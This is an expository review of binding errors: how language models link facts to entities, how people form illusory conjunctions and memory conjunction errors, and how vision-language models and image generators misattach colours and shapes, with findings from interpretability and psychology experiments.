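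Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and larger open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B often answered wrongly, unlike Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most models were nearly perfect when the text stated each fact in its own sentence, so the number of facts did not cause the errors. They also did much better when the sentence read "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets the model store one link at each name. These controls support the explanation that two links compete for one token.

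A model could score 75% without solving the problem. If it stored only one of the two links at each object, it would answer half the questions from those links and guess half of the rest correctly. The test also cannot distinguish true swaps from guesses, because only two objects are possible and the researchers discarded any other answer. The test required an immediate answer, whereas a model that reasons in writing can first restate the sentence as separate facts, which removes the difficulty.

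How the newer models succeed is unclear. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the models might compress "Bob prepares" into one combined signal, keep each person and verb together in a separate slot, or store one link at "food" and the other at the full stop. Because the models are closed, Bogdan and Lindsey could measure only their answers and could not tell from these which explanation is right.

### When the text changes a link

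A text can also change a link after stating it. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, followed by an instruction to swap the items in R and S and a question about what Box R contains. A model could update its record of the boxes as soon as it reads the instruction, or it could keep the original record and apply the swap only when it answers. In the second case, the question about Box R first leads to tag 0, the swap changes this to tag 1, and the model retrieves the sock, which has carried tag 1 from the start.

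The evidence favoured the late update. Information about the sock travelled to the answer from its original mention, without passing through an updated Box R. Replacing the vector at the full stop after the swap instruction had a limited effect, mainly on the answer for one box. Replacing the vector at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect, whichever box the question was about.

Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to answer 89% of questions correctly, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Different heads pass on the swap, update the box's position, convert the result into an address and fetch the object. To find those that select the address, they copied attention patterns from a prompt that listed Boxes R and S in the opposite order. For one group of heads, this raised the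 logit of "rabbit", the object at the other address, by 6.79. When they copied patterns from a prompt with the same boxes but new objects, the logit of the new object rose by only 0.26, so these heads pass on the object's address rather than the object itself.

The circuit is less clear outside that model. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 71% of questions correctly even with all its heads, and the corresponding group of heads did not clearly select the address. The evidence for tag matching also varied between models. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the tag in either the heads' queries or their keys redirected attention to another item. Changing both largely cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads match tags. In Gemma-3-12B, the effects were weak, and changing the queries redirected attention less often than a random vector did (4% against 8%). In the two Llama models, changing both did not cancel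 the effect. Late updating may be common, but these results support tag matching well in only one of the four models.

The circuit was also found in a narrow task with three boxes, single-word objects and one swap. Oh and Demberg found a similar flow of information with five boxes and an additional swap, but did not test whether the same heads could handle several successive changes. If the late update fails, the model should answer "rabbit", which Box R contained before the swap. This recombination error would come from an outdated link and would be unrelated to distance in the list.

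Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, also found that models assemble the relevant facts only when a question requires them. Their prompts described objects being put into seven boxes, removed and moved around. At the last token of the question, probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box named in the question (chance was 50%). Accuracy stayed below 30% when probes predicted the location of every object mentioned (chance was about 12%).

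Tang and colleagues also found a fault in how models handle the removal of an object from a box. The model marks the removed object with a tag that lowers its score, but the tag does not specify the box. This shortcut works in the usual test because each object appears only once. The researchers predicted that it would fail if a pill were in both Box 0 and Box 3 and the text removed it only from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the pill out of Box 3 in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. Erasing the tag restored the missing object in about three quarters of these failures, which supports the explanation.

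A probe could read the correct combination of box and object at the box's token, but erasing that information did not bring the removed object back. The model had the link between the removal and the box but did not use it, so this is a binding failure even though the result is an omission rather than a recombination error. Some changes of state cause a larger model less trouble. When the text removed an object and later put it into another box, CodeLlama-13B omitted it in 62% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 1%.

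### Do the findings depend on templates?

Most of these experiments repeat a fixed sentence pattern for each group. Counting groups may be useful only when a text consists of groups that are easy to count, so one could object that the mechanisms are responses to the test material. Gur-Arieh and colleagues addressed part of this objection by choosing each group's wording at random from 12 versions, such as "is stored in" and "ended up in", and the results did not change.

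Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. The pattern remained similar when the text became about ten times longer. Beyond that, the lexical signal weakened, while the positional signal gained influence but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long text less well than information from its beginning or end.

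*Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces that effect to training instead. When a training task required recall over long distances, models came to favour the beginning of the text, and when it mostly required recall of recent items, they favoured the end. Training on both produced weakness in the middle. The paper concludes that the effect does not come from a true loss of information. The two explanations are partly compatible, since the training tasks could be why a model's positional signal is sharp only at the ends. Even where the positional signal is blurred, the lexical or reflexive signal may preserve the link.

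Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote the filler in their padded prompts to contain nothing the model would need to track, and each fact still occupied one short clause, although they describe the prompts as open-ended text. The tests show that the mechanisms still work over longer distances and among irrelevant words, but not how well they work in prose that spreads facts about several people over many sentences and refers to them by pronouns. Bogdan and Lindsey came closer to such prose with their probe, which found the two slots in four-sentence character sketches that implied a trait without naming it. To test how the model used the slots, however, they used lists of statements like "Alice is tall".

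There is better evidence that models can track entities in stories. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories in which people carry objects between places. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right at every complexity level. Human readers had 40 seconds for each story. When they had to recall the place unaided, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest they saw. Models also did well when the objects had invented names or were implausible in the setting, so familiar associations between words cannot explain their success.

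These stories also came from templates, though more natural ones, and the researchers measured only answers and probabilities, not the mechanisms that produced them. The most complex stories had only four objects and four places, so the researchers did not test the long lists in which the positional signal becomes unreliable.

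## What research on illusory conjunctions in people shows

People also give one thing's properties to another. In a typical illusory conjunction, someone who glances at a red A and a blue X reports a blue A. As with a model that puts Bob in Paris, the cause can't be identified from the false report alone. The person may have joined the features wrongly, confused two locations or guessed.

### Letters between digits

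Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, tested for such errors by giving people two tasks at once. One of their displays briefly showed a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. Participants had to report the digits first and the letters second, which drew their attention away from the letters. They made few mistakes with the digits, but they often reported a letter in the colour of one of its neighbours.

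The argument depends on comparing two kinds of mistake. A conjunction error combines features that were both in the display, such as the shape of the A and the blue of the X. A feature error includes a feature that was not there, such as a green A when nothing was green. People who missed a colour and guessed, or who saw it badly, should name absent colours as well as present ones. Treisman and Schmidt found far more conjunction errors than feature errors, so participants must often have registered the colours in the display but joined them to the wrong letters.

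Comparing conjunction errors with feature errors is fair only if guessing is equally likely to produce either. This is easy to check in the experiment reported in *People with higher autistic traits show stronger binding for color–shape associations* (Chen, Watanabe and colleagues, 2023). Two letters appeared at the centre of a screen for 160 milliseconds, with two coloured shapes off to one side. Participants judged whether the letters were the same and then gave the colour of one of the shapes. The experiment used only red, yellow and blue. If the display contained a blue circle and a red square, and participants were asked about the circle, "red" was a conjunction error and "yellow" a feature error. Someone guessing evenly among the three colours would give both answers equally often. Suppose 16% of answers are conjunction errors and 6% are feature errors. Guesses of this kind then explain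 about 6 of the 16 percentage points, and the other 10 need another explanation.

### Attention as the glue

Treisman and Schmidt were testing an explanation from *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980). According to this theory, the visual system first registers features such as colour and orientation separately, automatically and across the whole scene at once. Attention then moves to one location at a time and joins the features there into a single object. Features outside the focus of attention remain unlinked, so the visual system may combine them at random. Expectations limit these errors, so even an inattentive person is unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky.

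Treisman and Gelade also predicted that if people register single features across the whole scene at once, they should find a blue letter among green and brown ones about equally fast however many letters there are. Finding a green T among brown Ts and green Xs should take longer as letters are added, because every distractor shares a feature with the target and people would have to attend to the letters one by one to find the right combination.

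Six participants searched displays of up to 30 letters. When the target was a combination of features, each additional letter added about 29 milliseconds to finding it and about 67 milliseconds to deciding that it was absent. A one-by-one search should produce a ratio of about one to two, because people find the target halfway through on average but must check every letter to rule it out. When a single feature identified the target, each additional letter added only about 3 milliseconds. Going from 5 letters to 30 therefore added about 0.7 seconds to finding a combination, but less than 0.1 seconds to the search for a single feature.

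In another experiment, which bears more directly on binding, Treisman and Gelade asked participants which of two possible targets had appeared and where. When participants placed a single-feature target far from its true location, they still identified it correctly 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they misplaced a target defined by a combination of features, they identified it correctly exactly 50% of the time. People could thus know that a feature was present without knowing where it was, but they could not do this for combinations. In a second version that equalised the exposure times, the figures were 75% and 45%.

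Other researchers have questioned whether people search one item at a time. Pashler (1987) found that in smaller displays each additional item slowed people by nearly the same amount whether the target was present or absent. If people checked items one by one and stopped at the target, each item would slow them half as much when the target was present. People also found the target faster when the display contained extra copies of it, so they were probably not checking every item. Pashler proposed that they search clump by clump and process the items within each clump together. That would change how attention works in the theory, but features within a clump could still be wrongly combined.

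### Blurred vision, hard decisions and guesses

A more serious objection is that the experiments may not have measured attention. *Illusory conjunctions: Does inattention really matter?* points out that Treisman and Schmidt found more conjunction errors than feature errors only when participants had the competing task. That condition also differed from the easier one in how long the display lasted, how certain participants were about where to look and how soon they could report. Any of these differences might have caused the errors.

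Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, offers an explanation based on peripheral vision, meaning vision away from the point of gaze. On this account, peripheral vision summarises each region of the scene with a large set of statistics, and the regions grow with distance from the point of gaze. The summary might record that a region contains white, black, horizontal and vertical, and how these tend to occur together, without preserving each line exactly. In crowded displays of white horizontal and black vertical lines, people reported white vertical lines even though they were attending to the right place, so lack of attention cannot explain those errors.

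Rosenholtz's group also built a computer model of the summary. It generates new images that share the original's statistics but are otherwise random, so any difference between these images reflects information the summary has lost. *Visual Attention in Crisis* describes a patch with no white vertical line from which the model generated an image that had one. People's ability to tell crowded patches apart in peripheral vision predicted how hard they found the corresponding searches, including searches that feature integration theory has trouble explaining.

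The effect of a second task needs a separate explanation, because experimenters can add the task without changing the display. Rosenholtz suggests that people can only make decisions of limited complexity at one time. Two tasks with two possible answers each become one decision among four combinations, which people may simplify and so get wrong. In this account, the second task makes the decision harder rather than taking away attention that binds features together.

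*Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025) replies to the claim that research on attention is in crisis by arguing that attention has served well as a loose concept. The dispute has limited relevance to binding, because a missing link between features is a binding failure whether attention or peripheral vision is to blame. For example, a summary might preserve "white" and "vertical" but not whether they belonged to the same line. An error that arises only because the decision was too complex is different, since the link may have been available.

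Confusion about location is another possible cause. *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019) describes an experiment by Vul and Rich, who showed people arrays of coloured letters and cued one letter for them to report. When the cue was imprecise, people often reported features of nearby letters, and they were as likely to take the identity and colour from two different letters as from the same one. If they had simply picked the wrong letter, both features should have come from that letter.

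Suppose people take the identity from a neighbouring letter on 30% of trials, and the colour from that neighbour equally often. If they always choose whole letters, both features come from the neighbour on 30% of trials and no report mixes the two letters. If they choose each feature independently, both come from the neighbour on only 9% of trials (0.3 × 0.3), and 42% of reports mix the letters (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Vul and Rich concluded that the visual system samples features from a limited region of space and time, and combines them arbitrarily when the region includes several objects. On this account, a neighbour's features enter the report because location is uncertain, and the mixtures arise because nothing holds each letter's features together.

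Eye movements distort where people perceive brief flashes, so if uncertainty about location were enough to cause illusory conjunctions, these should become more common while the eyes are moving. Reuther and colleagues tested this by showing ten trained observers pairs of letters for 20 milliseconds before, during or after an eye movement. Illusory conjunctions rose only slightly, and only for letters that appeared during the movement and close to central vision. After a second experiment on this case, the researchers concluded that eye movements do not disrupt feature integration.

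The comparison with absent features also leaves one kind of guess uncorrected. Someone might register that a display contained red and blue but not which shape had which colour. If they guess between the two colours, half of their answers will be conjunction errors and none will be feature errors. In the earlier illustration, the 10 percentage points left after correcting for blind guesses could come from people guessing between two unattached colours on 20% of trials, without ever seeing a red circle. Feature integration theory allows for both guessing and misperception, since it holds that unattended features have no links and that the visual system may then join them wrongly.

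Prior associations between colours and shapes also make conjunction errors hard to interpret. Japanese participants tend to match circles with red, triangles with yellow and squares with blue. When asked to choose a colour for a circle, 34% chose red, where chance was 12.5%. Chen and colleagues report that people make more conjunction errors when the colours in a display go against these associations, and interpret this as stronger binding of the expected pairs. But a person who missed the circle's colour might guess "red" because it seems to suit a circle. This guess counts as correct if the circle was red, and as a conjunction error if the circle was yellow and the triangle red. Such guesses would therefore add conjunction errors in displays that go against the associations, even if binding were equally accurate in both kinds of display.

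### Evidence that the errors are more than guesses

Treisman and Gelade describe an earlier study in which participants did not have to name colours. They saw two coloured shapes, then two more, and judged whether the pairs were the same. When the second pair had the same shapes with their colours swapped, participants often wrongly answered "same", as one would expect if they remembered all four features but not which colour went with which shape. Even when they answered correctly, the swap added a constant amount to their response times, which suggests that they checked the combinations separately from the features.

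People can also combine parts of different letters. A P and the diagonal stroke of a Q make an R, but a B has no such stroke, so P and B can serve as a control. Reuther and colleagues describe an experiment by Briand and Klein in which people saw one of these pairs and judged whether it contained an R. Directing their attention to the right location in advance helped more with P and Q than with P and B. This supports a link between attention and binding, because attention mattered more when the parts of a false R were available. The extra benefit appeared when the cue was near the letters, but not when an arrow at the centre of the screen pointed to them.

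Illusory conjunctions are also more common between items with similar colours or similar letter shapes, even when people identify the individual features almost perfectly. Poor perception of the features cannot easily explain that pattern. Even guessing among the colours people had seen does not explain it either, because similarity should then make no difference.

Other experiments use longer displays. Crayen, Treue and Esghaei (2024), in *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features*, showed 18 people two sets of moving dots for seconds at a time. At the edge of the screen, for example, red dots moved up and green dots moved down. Participants looked at the centre and used a joystick to report continuously which way the red dots at the edge were moving. They were correct 69% of the time when the dots at the centre had the same pairing of colour and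 direction, 56% when each colour at the centre moved in both directions, and 44% when the pairing at the centre was reversed.

Random guessing would pull accuracy towards 50% but would not make it depend on the pairing at the centre. Both colours and both directions were present at the edge, so the wrong answers added no new colour or direction. Results were similar with yellow and blue dots, so the effect does not depend on how the eye handles red and green. A narrow blank gap between the centre and the edge reduced the difference between matching and reversed pairings from 25 to 16 percentage points. Crayen and colleagues had reasoned that the gap should make no difference if poor peripheral vision alone caused the errors. Participants might still have sometimes reported the direction at the centre by mistake, which would look the same in the joystick data.

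Researchers also dispute whether the brain needs to bind features. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that the binding problem may come from assuming that separate brain areas process colour, shape and motion. They cite recordings in which the same neurons respond to several features, and a large study of patients that found no reliable match between damage to a supposedly specialised area and loss of one kind of perception. In their view, the visual cortex represents patterns of features that naturally occur together. This weakens the claim that the brain first separates every feature and then has to reassemble them. The false reports still need explaining, and they are most useful as evidence when the features in a display are paired arbitrarily.

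### Swaps in working memory

People can also bind features correctly when they see them but lose the link later. Treisman and Gelade proposed that an object's features may separate as memory fades or other material interferes, and may then recombine. In working memory, which holds information for a few seconds, a swap error occurs when a person reports the value of another item that was present instead of the value asked for.

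To study swaps, Fallon, Mattiesing and colleagues asked people to remember the directions of two coloured arrows (*Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention*, 2018). Later, an arrow in one of the colours appeared, and participants rotated it to the direction they remembered for that colour. They could choose any angle, so the researchers could measure how far each response was from the direction of the correct arrow and from that of the other one. A question with two possible answers could not distinguish an imprecise memory from a swap or a guess.

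Researchers separate these possibilities with a mixture model, which treats the responses as a blend of three kinds. For two arrows, the probability density of a response r, measured in degrees, is

p(r) = (1 − s − g) · V(r − t) + s · V(r − n) + g/360

where t is the direction of the arrow asked about and n the direction of the other arrow. V is a bell curve wrapped around a circle, and its width reflects how precise memory is. The proportion of swaps is s, and the proportion of random guesses is g. Guesses spread evenly over the full circle, whereas swaps cluster around n. A computer finds the values of s, g and the width that best fit all the responses.

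As a hypothetical example of the correction, 1,000 trials might include 240 random guesses. About 20 of those guesses should fall within 15 degrees of the other arrow, because that range covers 30 of the 360 degrees. If 80 responses fall there, and the two arrows point in very different directions, that is about 60 more than random guessing would produce.

Fallon and colleagues used this approach to test how irrelevant items affect memory. In one condition, participants memorised a pair of arrows and then had to ignore a second pair. In another, they had to replace the first pair with the second. The displays were the same apart from a letter T that marked the arrows to remember. Ignoring the second pair increased swaps, even after allowing for the longer time participants had to remember the first, but replacing the first pair did not. How often people swap items therefore depends on what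 they do with the items as well as how many there are. Swaps after ignoring also depended more on whether the two pairs shared colours and locations.

The model corrects for random guesses but not for informed ones. Participants who have forgotten the magenta arrow may give the direction of the green arrow because it is the only one they remember. Their responses will cluster around the green arrow's direction, just as they would if they had wrongly linked that direction to magenta. The parameter s includes both kinds of error, so a researcher needs further evidence to tell them apart, such as how confident participants were or what they report when asked about the other arrow.

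### Recombining what was learned separately

Memory conjunction errors are the closest human counterpart to language models mixing stored facts. In a typical experiment, people study a list that includes "snowman" and "football". Later they see a longer list and say which words they studied. They often accept "snowball", which was not on the first list, and they accept it more often than entirely new words. People also mistakenly recognise faces that combine features of different faces they studied.

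Unlike illusory conjunctions, these errors cannot be caused by a crowded or very brief display, because people see each word clearly, by itself and for long enough to read it. They correctly remember parts of separate events but wrongly claim that those parts occurred together.

One explanation is that people store the parts of a word separately and later recombine them. Another is that both halves of "snowball" feel familiar, and people accept the word without recalling the halves occurring together. On the second explanation, memory contains no wrong link between the halves. People may even correctly remember "snowman", which would give them a reason to doubt "snowball", but not use that memory.

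To help decide between these explanations, researchers also test words with only one studied part, such as "snowflake". People usually accept these less often than words with two studied parts, so one familiar part does not explain the whole effect, though the added familiarity of the second might. The error is also easier to make in recognition than in recall, because the experimenter supplies the false combination and the participant only has to accept it. Producing "snowball" without prompting is therefore stronger evidence of recombination.

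### When an error counts as misbinding

The disputes over these experiments suggest how to recognise misbinding. In the earlier example, a person sees a blue circle and a red square and wrongly says that the circle was red.

| What happened | Expected answers about the circle | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| The person missed the colours and guessed | Red and yellow equally often | Low confidence |
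| The person registered both colours but not which shape had which | Red or blue, rarely yellow | Low confidence |
| The person linked red to the circle | Red | Confidence can be high |
| The person associates circles with red | Red more often than yellow | "Red" even when the display contains no red |

The second and third rows are both binding failures, because the person registered the colours but did not attach them to the right shapes. Only in the third did the person make a false link. Many studies call both "misbinding".

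To call an error misbinding, a researcher therefore needs evidence that the person registered the parts. In the matching experiment, people could be asked to detect a new colour as well as an exchange of colours. If they notice the new colour but miss the exchange, they have remembered the colours but not which item had which. The wrong value must also come from another item more often than it would if people were guessing and equally likely to choose values that were absent. Researchers can also check by using displays that lack the parts needed for the error, like the P and B that cannot make an R.

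Experiments should use arbitrary pairings, or use each pairing and its reverse equally often, so that researchers can measure the effect of prior associations. Confidence ratings can help distinguish a false link from a choice between unattached features, and Chen and colleagues collected them on a scale from 1 to 6 after every answer. These ratings are not decisive, because people can be confident in a familiar association or unsure of a link they formed. Asking about both objects gives a more direct test. If the person also reports that the square was blue, the two colours were probably swapped, whereas a second "red" suggests that one colour was lost.

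## The view that shared features interfere: errors in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images or generate images from text, make errors that resemble illusory conjunctions. Given a picture of a green square and a red circle, such a model may report a red square. One explanation is that the model uses the same internal code for "red" whichever object is red, and that objects with overlapping codes interfere with each other when the model processes them at the same time. On this view, the shared code that helps the model generalise also causes these errors.

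### Two ways to represent coloured shapes

Suppose a network has to represent scenes with two colours and two shapes. In a compositional code, it has one unit each for red, green, square and circle, and represents an object by activating the units for its colour and its shape. In a conjunctive code, it has a separate unit for every combination.

| Code | Active units for a red square and a green circle | Active units for a green square and a red circle |
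|---|---|---|
| Compositional | red, green, square, circle | red, green, square, circle |
| Conjunctive | red-square, green-circle | green-square, red-circle |

The compositional code has the same ambiguity as Greff and colleagues' example of the apple and the pear. The conjunctive code avoids it, but with eight colours and eight shapes it needs 64 units, compared with 16 for the compositional code. The conjunctive code also generalises poorly. If a network with a compositional code learns something about red squares, it can apply that to red circles, because both activate the unit for red. With a conjunctive code, the two objects have no unit in common, so the network would have to learn the same thing separately for red circles.

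Vision models cut an image into patches and give each patch its own vector, rather than adding the whole image into one set of units, so "green" and "square" can stay together at the square's location. Interference can still arise when the model searches those vectors. For example, a query for a green T might give each object one point per matching feature. The green T scores 2, a green L or a red T scores 1, and a red L scores 0. If the image contains dozens of half-matches, much of the model's attention goes to the wrong objects, and their features mix into the answer. With a conjunctive code, every object except the green T would score 0.

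The view therefore predicts that objects interfere more when they share more features. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that researchers can thus use errors to learn how a model encodes objects, even in closed models whose vectors they cannot read. The view also suggests processing objects one at a time as a remedy.

### Search, counting and feature triplets

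Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested the prediction on four models that have since been replaced: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. They adapted Treisman and Gelade's search task, measuring accuracy instead of response time. Each image contained 4 to 50 distractors, and half also contained a target.

When the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models were always right, however many distractors there were. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. The number of objects alone cannot explain this difference. But the models could find the green circle by colour alone, while finding the green L also required telling an L from a T. The comparison did not include a search for a shape alone, so some of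 the decline could come from poor perception of shapes in crowded images.

A second experiment measured the opportunity for interference more directly. Campbell and colleagues define a feature triplet as three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. Their example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, where the first two share a colour and the last two share a shape. Two colours and two shapes can form four kinds of object, and the image contains three of them. The fourth, a yellow X, is the false object that the view predicts. If the X and the yellow triangle swapped colours, the scene would contain a yellow X and two green triangles, which have the same features in the same numbers as the original objects.

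A model that kept only a tally of features could therefore make this error, but a tally does not explain why triplets should be especially hard. If the model assigned the three colours to the three shapes at random, the X would be green two times out of three, and the whole description would then be correct. For three objects that share no features, such as a green X, a red triangle and a yellow circle, only one of the six possible assignments is correct. Random assignment would therefore make triplets easier. Triplets should be harder only if similar objects interfere with each other more than dissimilar ones do, as Ku and colleagues propose.

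The models described scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 three-dimensional objects, and the researchers counted the edits each description needed to match the scene. Errors rose with both the number of objects and the number of triplets. Errors also rose with the number of triplets when four image generators (Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, Parti and Muse) drew scenes from descriptions and people checked the results.

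These results support interference between similar objects, but they do not show that the errors were mostly false combinations, because the edit count also includes objects that a model left out. The researchers varied the number of triplets by changing how diverse the colours and shapes were, and objects in less diverse scenes are easier to confuse or skip. Their counting experiment suggests that this matters, since models counted worst when all the objects had the same colour and shape, which makes a false combination of the two impossible. Campbell and colleagues attribute the poor counting to interference too, but that interference would have to concern which object is where rather than which colour goes with which shape.

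Splitting objects across separate images reduced errors. In another task, GPT-4v listed the features of six objects correctly 85% of the time when they appeared in one image, and 100% of the time when each pair had its own image. GPT-4o improved from 97% to 100%, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was perfect in both conditions. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from earlier work, in which a model asked to describe one cell of a grid puzzle reported a triangle with an X inside, combining shapes from two adjacent cells. Cutting the grid into separate images made such errors much less common.

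### Evidence from open models

Campbell and colleagues used closed models, so they had to infer the compositional code from errors. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues looked for it inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026). They gave the model images of single letters in four colours and four shapes, averaged its vectors for each combination over 81 positions, and measured how similar the vectors for different combinations were. If the code is compositional, the vector for a red L should be moderately similar to those for a red T and a green L, whereas if it is conjunctive, the vector should resemble neither.

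The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. Even a perfectly compositional code would correlate with the conjunctive pattern, because every object is most similar to itself in both ideal patterns. If objects that share one feature count as half similar, that correlation would be about 0.63, so the observed figure is not evidence of a partly conjunctive code. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B also matched the compositional pattern better than the conjunctive one (0.83 against 0.56, and 0.62 against 0.46), though less closely than the first model did.

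The researchers looked for interference in images with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape, and the rest shared neither. Of the attention that went to distractors, most went to those that shared a feature with the target. The view predicts this, but the finding is a comparison of averages. The researchers did not change the attention in this experiment to see whether errors followed, so the link from misdirected attention to wrong answers is less secure than the links that interventions established in the text experiments.

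### How much binding information an image encoder keeps

A vision-language model could lose the link between colour and shape in its image encoder, the network that turns patches into vectors, or later, when the language model uses those vectors. Huang and colleagues propose a measure that helps separate these possibilities. Let O be the list of which objects are present in a scene, where each object is a combination of features, and let Z be the model's representation of the scene. Binding information is

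B(Z) = I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects, measured in bits, before anyone reads the representation, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Some of this information comes from the features alone, since knowing that nothing is green rules out a green square. With F as the list of features present, the amount beyond that is

B*(Z) = I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

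Suppose the two scenes in the example with two colours and two shapes are equally likely. There is then one bit of uncertainty about the objects, and the list of features cannot reduce it because both scenes contain all four features. A compositional code that adds the objects together contains zero bits of binding information, and the conjunctive code contains one.

Huang and colleagues estimate the remaining uncertainty from the errors of probes that predict whether each possible object is present. They tested DINOv2-Large, a widely used image encoder, on images of 18 coloured shapes drawn from 64 possible combinations. The uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits. The encoder's summary vector for the whole image contained 19.4 bits of binding information (48.5% of that uncertainty), and the full set of patch vectors contained 36.8 bits (92.2%).

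A linear probe on the summary vector recovered less than 1% of the binding information beyond what the features explained. A probe that could multiply entries of the vector together recovered 38%. Much of the binding information was therefore in products of colour and shape information, as in Smolensky's method, and would have appeared to be missing with a linear probe alone.

Vision-language models usually pass the patch vectors to the language model, not only the summary. If their encoders resemble DINOv2, most of the links survive encoding, and the errors arise when the language model retrieves them. The attention results for Qwen2.5-VL suggest the same. The evidence is indirect because the model may not use everything these probes can read.

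### Pointing at objects one by one

In feature integration theory, people avoid false combinations by attending to one location at a time. Some vision-language models use a comparable procedure called pointing, writing the coordinates of each object before they answer. Haputhanthri and colleagues examined whether the attention of Molmo-7B, which was trained to point, actually moves from object to object.

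As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on the corresponding object, most precisely in layer 19. The researchers then replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another. This made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates, and the effect was also strongest in layer 19. The researchers traced the effect to a small set of attention heads in that layer, which they call search heads.

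The interventions also suggested how the search proceeds. When the researchers inserted the pattern for a later object early in the sequence, the model continued from that object and skipped those in between. When they inserted the pattern for an earlier object later on, the model returned to where it had been and continued instead of starting again from the earlier object, so it apparently keeps a record of the objects it has already covered. Similar heads exist in Qwen2.5-VL. Stopping a few of them from attending to the image greatly reduced accuracy, while doing the same to random heads had little effect.

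To test pointing as a remedy, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on search images with a single target among 50 objects. One version answered immediately, and the other, the pointing version, first gave the position, shape and colour of each object. Both were almost perfect on new images with one target, even though the targets were combinations of colour and shape that had not been targets in training. With several targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version remained accurate. For counting, they trained the models on images with at most 10 objects and tested them on images with 11 to 15. The version that answered immediately fell to 0%, while the pointing version generalised well.

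The benefit seems to come from stating a location before reporting what is there. Writing more text does not explain it, because accuracy was lower when the model wrote dots in place of coordinates or gave the coordinates after each description. Campbell and colleagues had asked their models to describe each shape before answering, and conjunction search still got worse in crowded images.

Campbell and colleagues predicted that ordinary fine-tuning could remove binding errors only by replacing the compositional code with a conjunctive one, which would harm generalisation. The version that answered immediately did generalise badly, but this does not confirm that its code for colours and shapes changed, because it could instead have learned a shortcut, such as a statistical regularity of images with exactly one target.

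Pointing also has practical limits. The researchers generated the correct sequence of points for every artificial training image, which would be difficult to do for open-ended tasks. On photographs, the pointing version generalised better to larger counts, but both versions struggled even with counts they had seen in training.

### Attributes that leak in generated images

Image generators have the reverse task of attaching the attributes in a text to the right objects in a picture. *CoBind* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In an attribute swap, all the objects and attributes appear but the attributes are on the wrong objects, as when the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup" produces a blue apple and a red cup. In attribute leakage, one attribute appears on several objects, as when the same prompt produces a red apple and a red cup.

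Results in *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) suggest that poor knowledge of colours or objects does not explain the failures. In one setting, the generator gave a single object the right colour 94% of the time and drew both of two requested objects 88% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would draw two objects with the right colours in about 78% of cases (0.88 × 0.94 × 0.94). It did so in 19%, and the paper's method raised this only to 24%.

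*DifFRACT* (2026) traced leakage to particular internal features of an image generator. For the apple and the cup, features for "red" weakly influenced the part of the network that made the cup blue. Across 16 prompts with a red and a blue object, strengthening those features turned the blue object red in 25% of images. In 62.5%, the surroundings turned red instead. The red features can therefore cause leakage, but the intervention was too imprecise to show that they explain most of it.

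Image generators can get an object's colour wrong even when the prompt contains no other object. *SANEval* (2026) scored how well generators followed prompts with different numbers of objects. GPT Image 1's colour score fell from 0.62 with one object to 0.45 with more than ten, and Nano Banana's fell from 0.67 to 0.39. The decline fits interference between objects, but such interference can't explain why the scores were already far below 1 with one object.

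Learned associations are another possible cause. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) studied image generators used as classifiers, which judge a caption by how well it helps them reconstruct an image. The paper traced their errors in matching colours to objects partly to learned associations between colours and objects that often occur together. That part of the error reversed when the images broke the usual pairings, whereas interference between shared features should not depend on whether a pairing is typical.

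### Attribute errors without misbinding

A model can also describe an object wrongly because it misperceives the attribute. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) asked three small vision-language models yes-or-no questions about photographs, such as whether a jacket was leather. When the right answer was no, the models answered yes to 32–47% of questions about colour and 16–26% about material.

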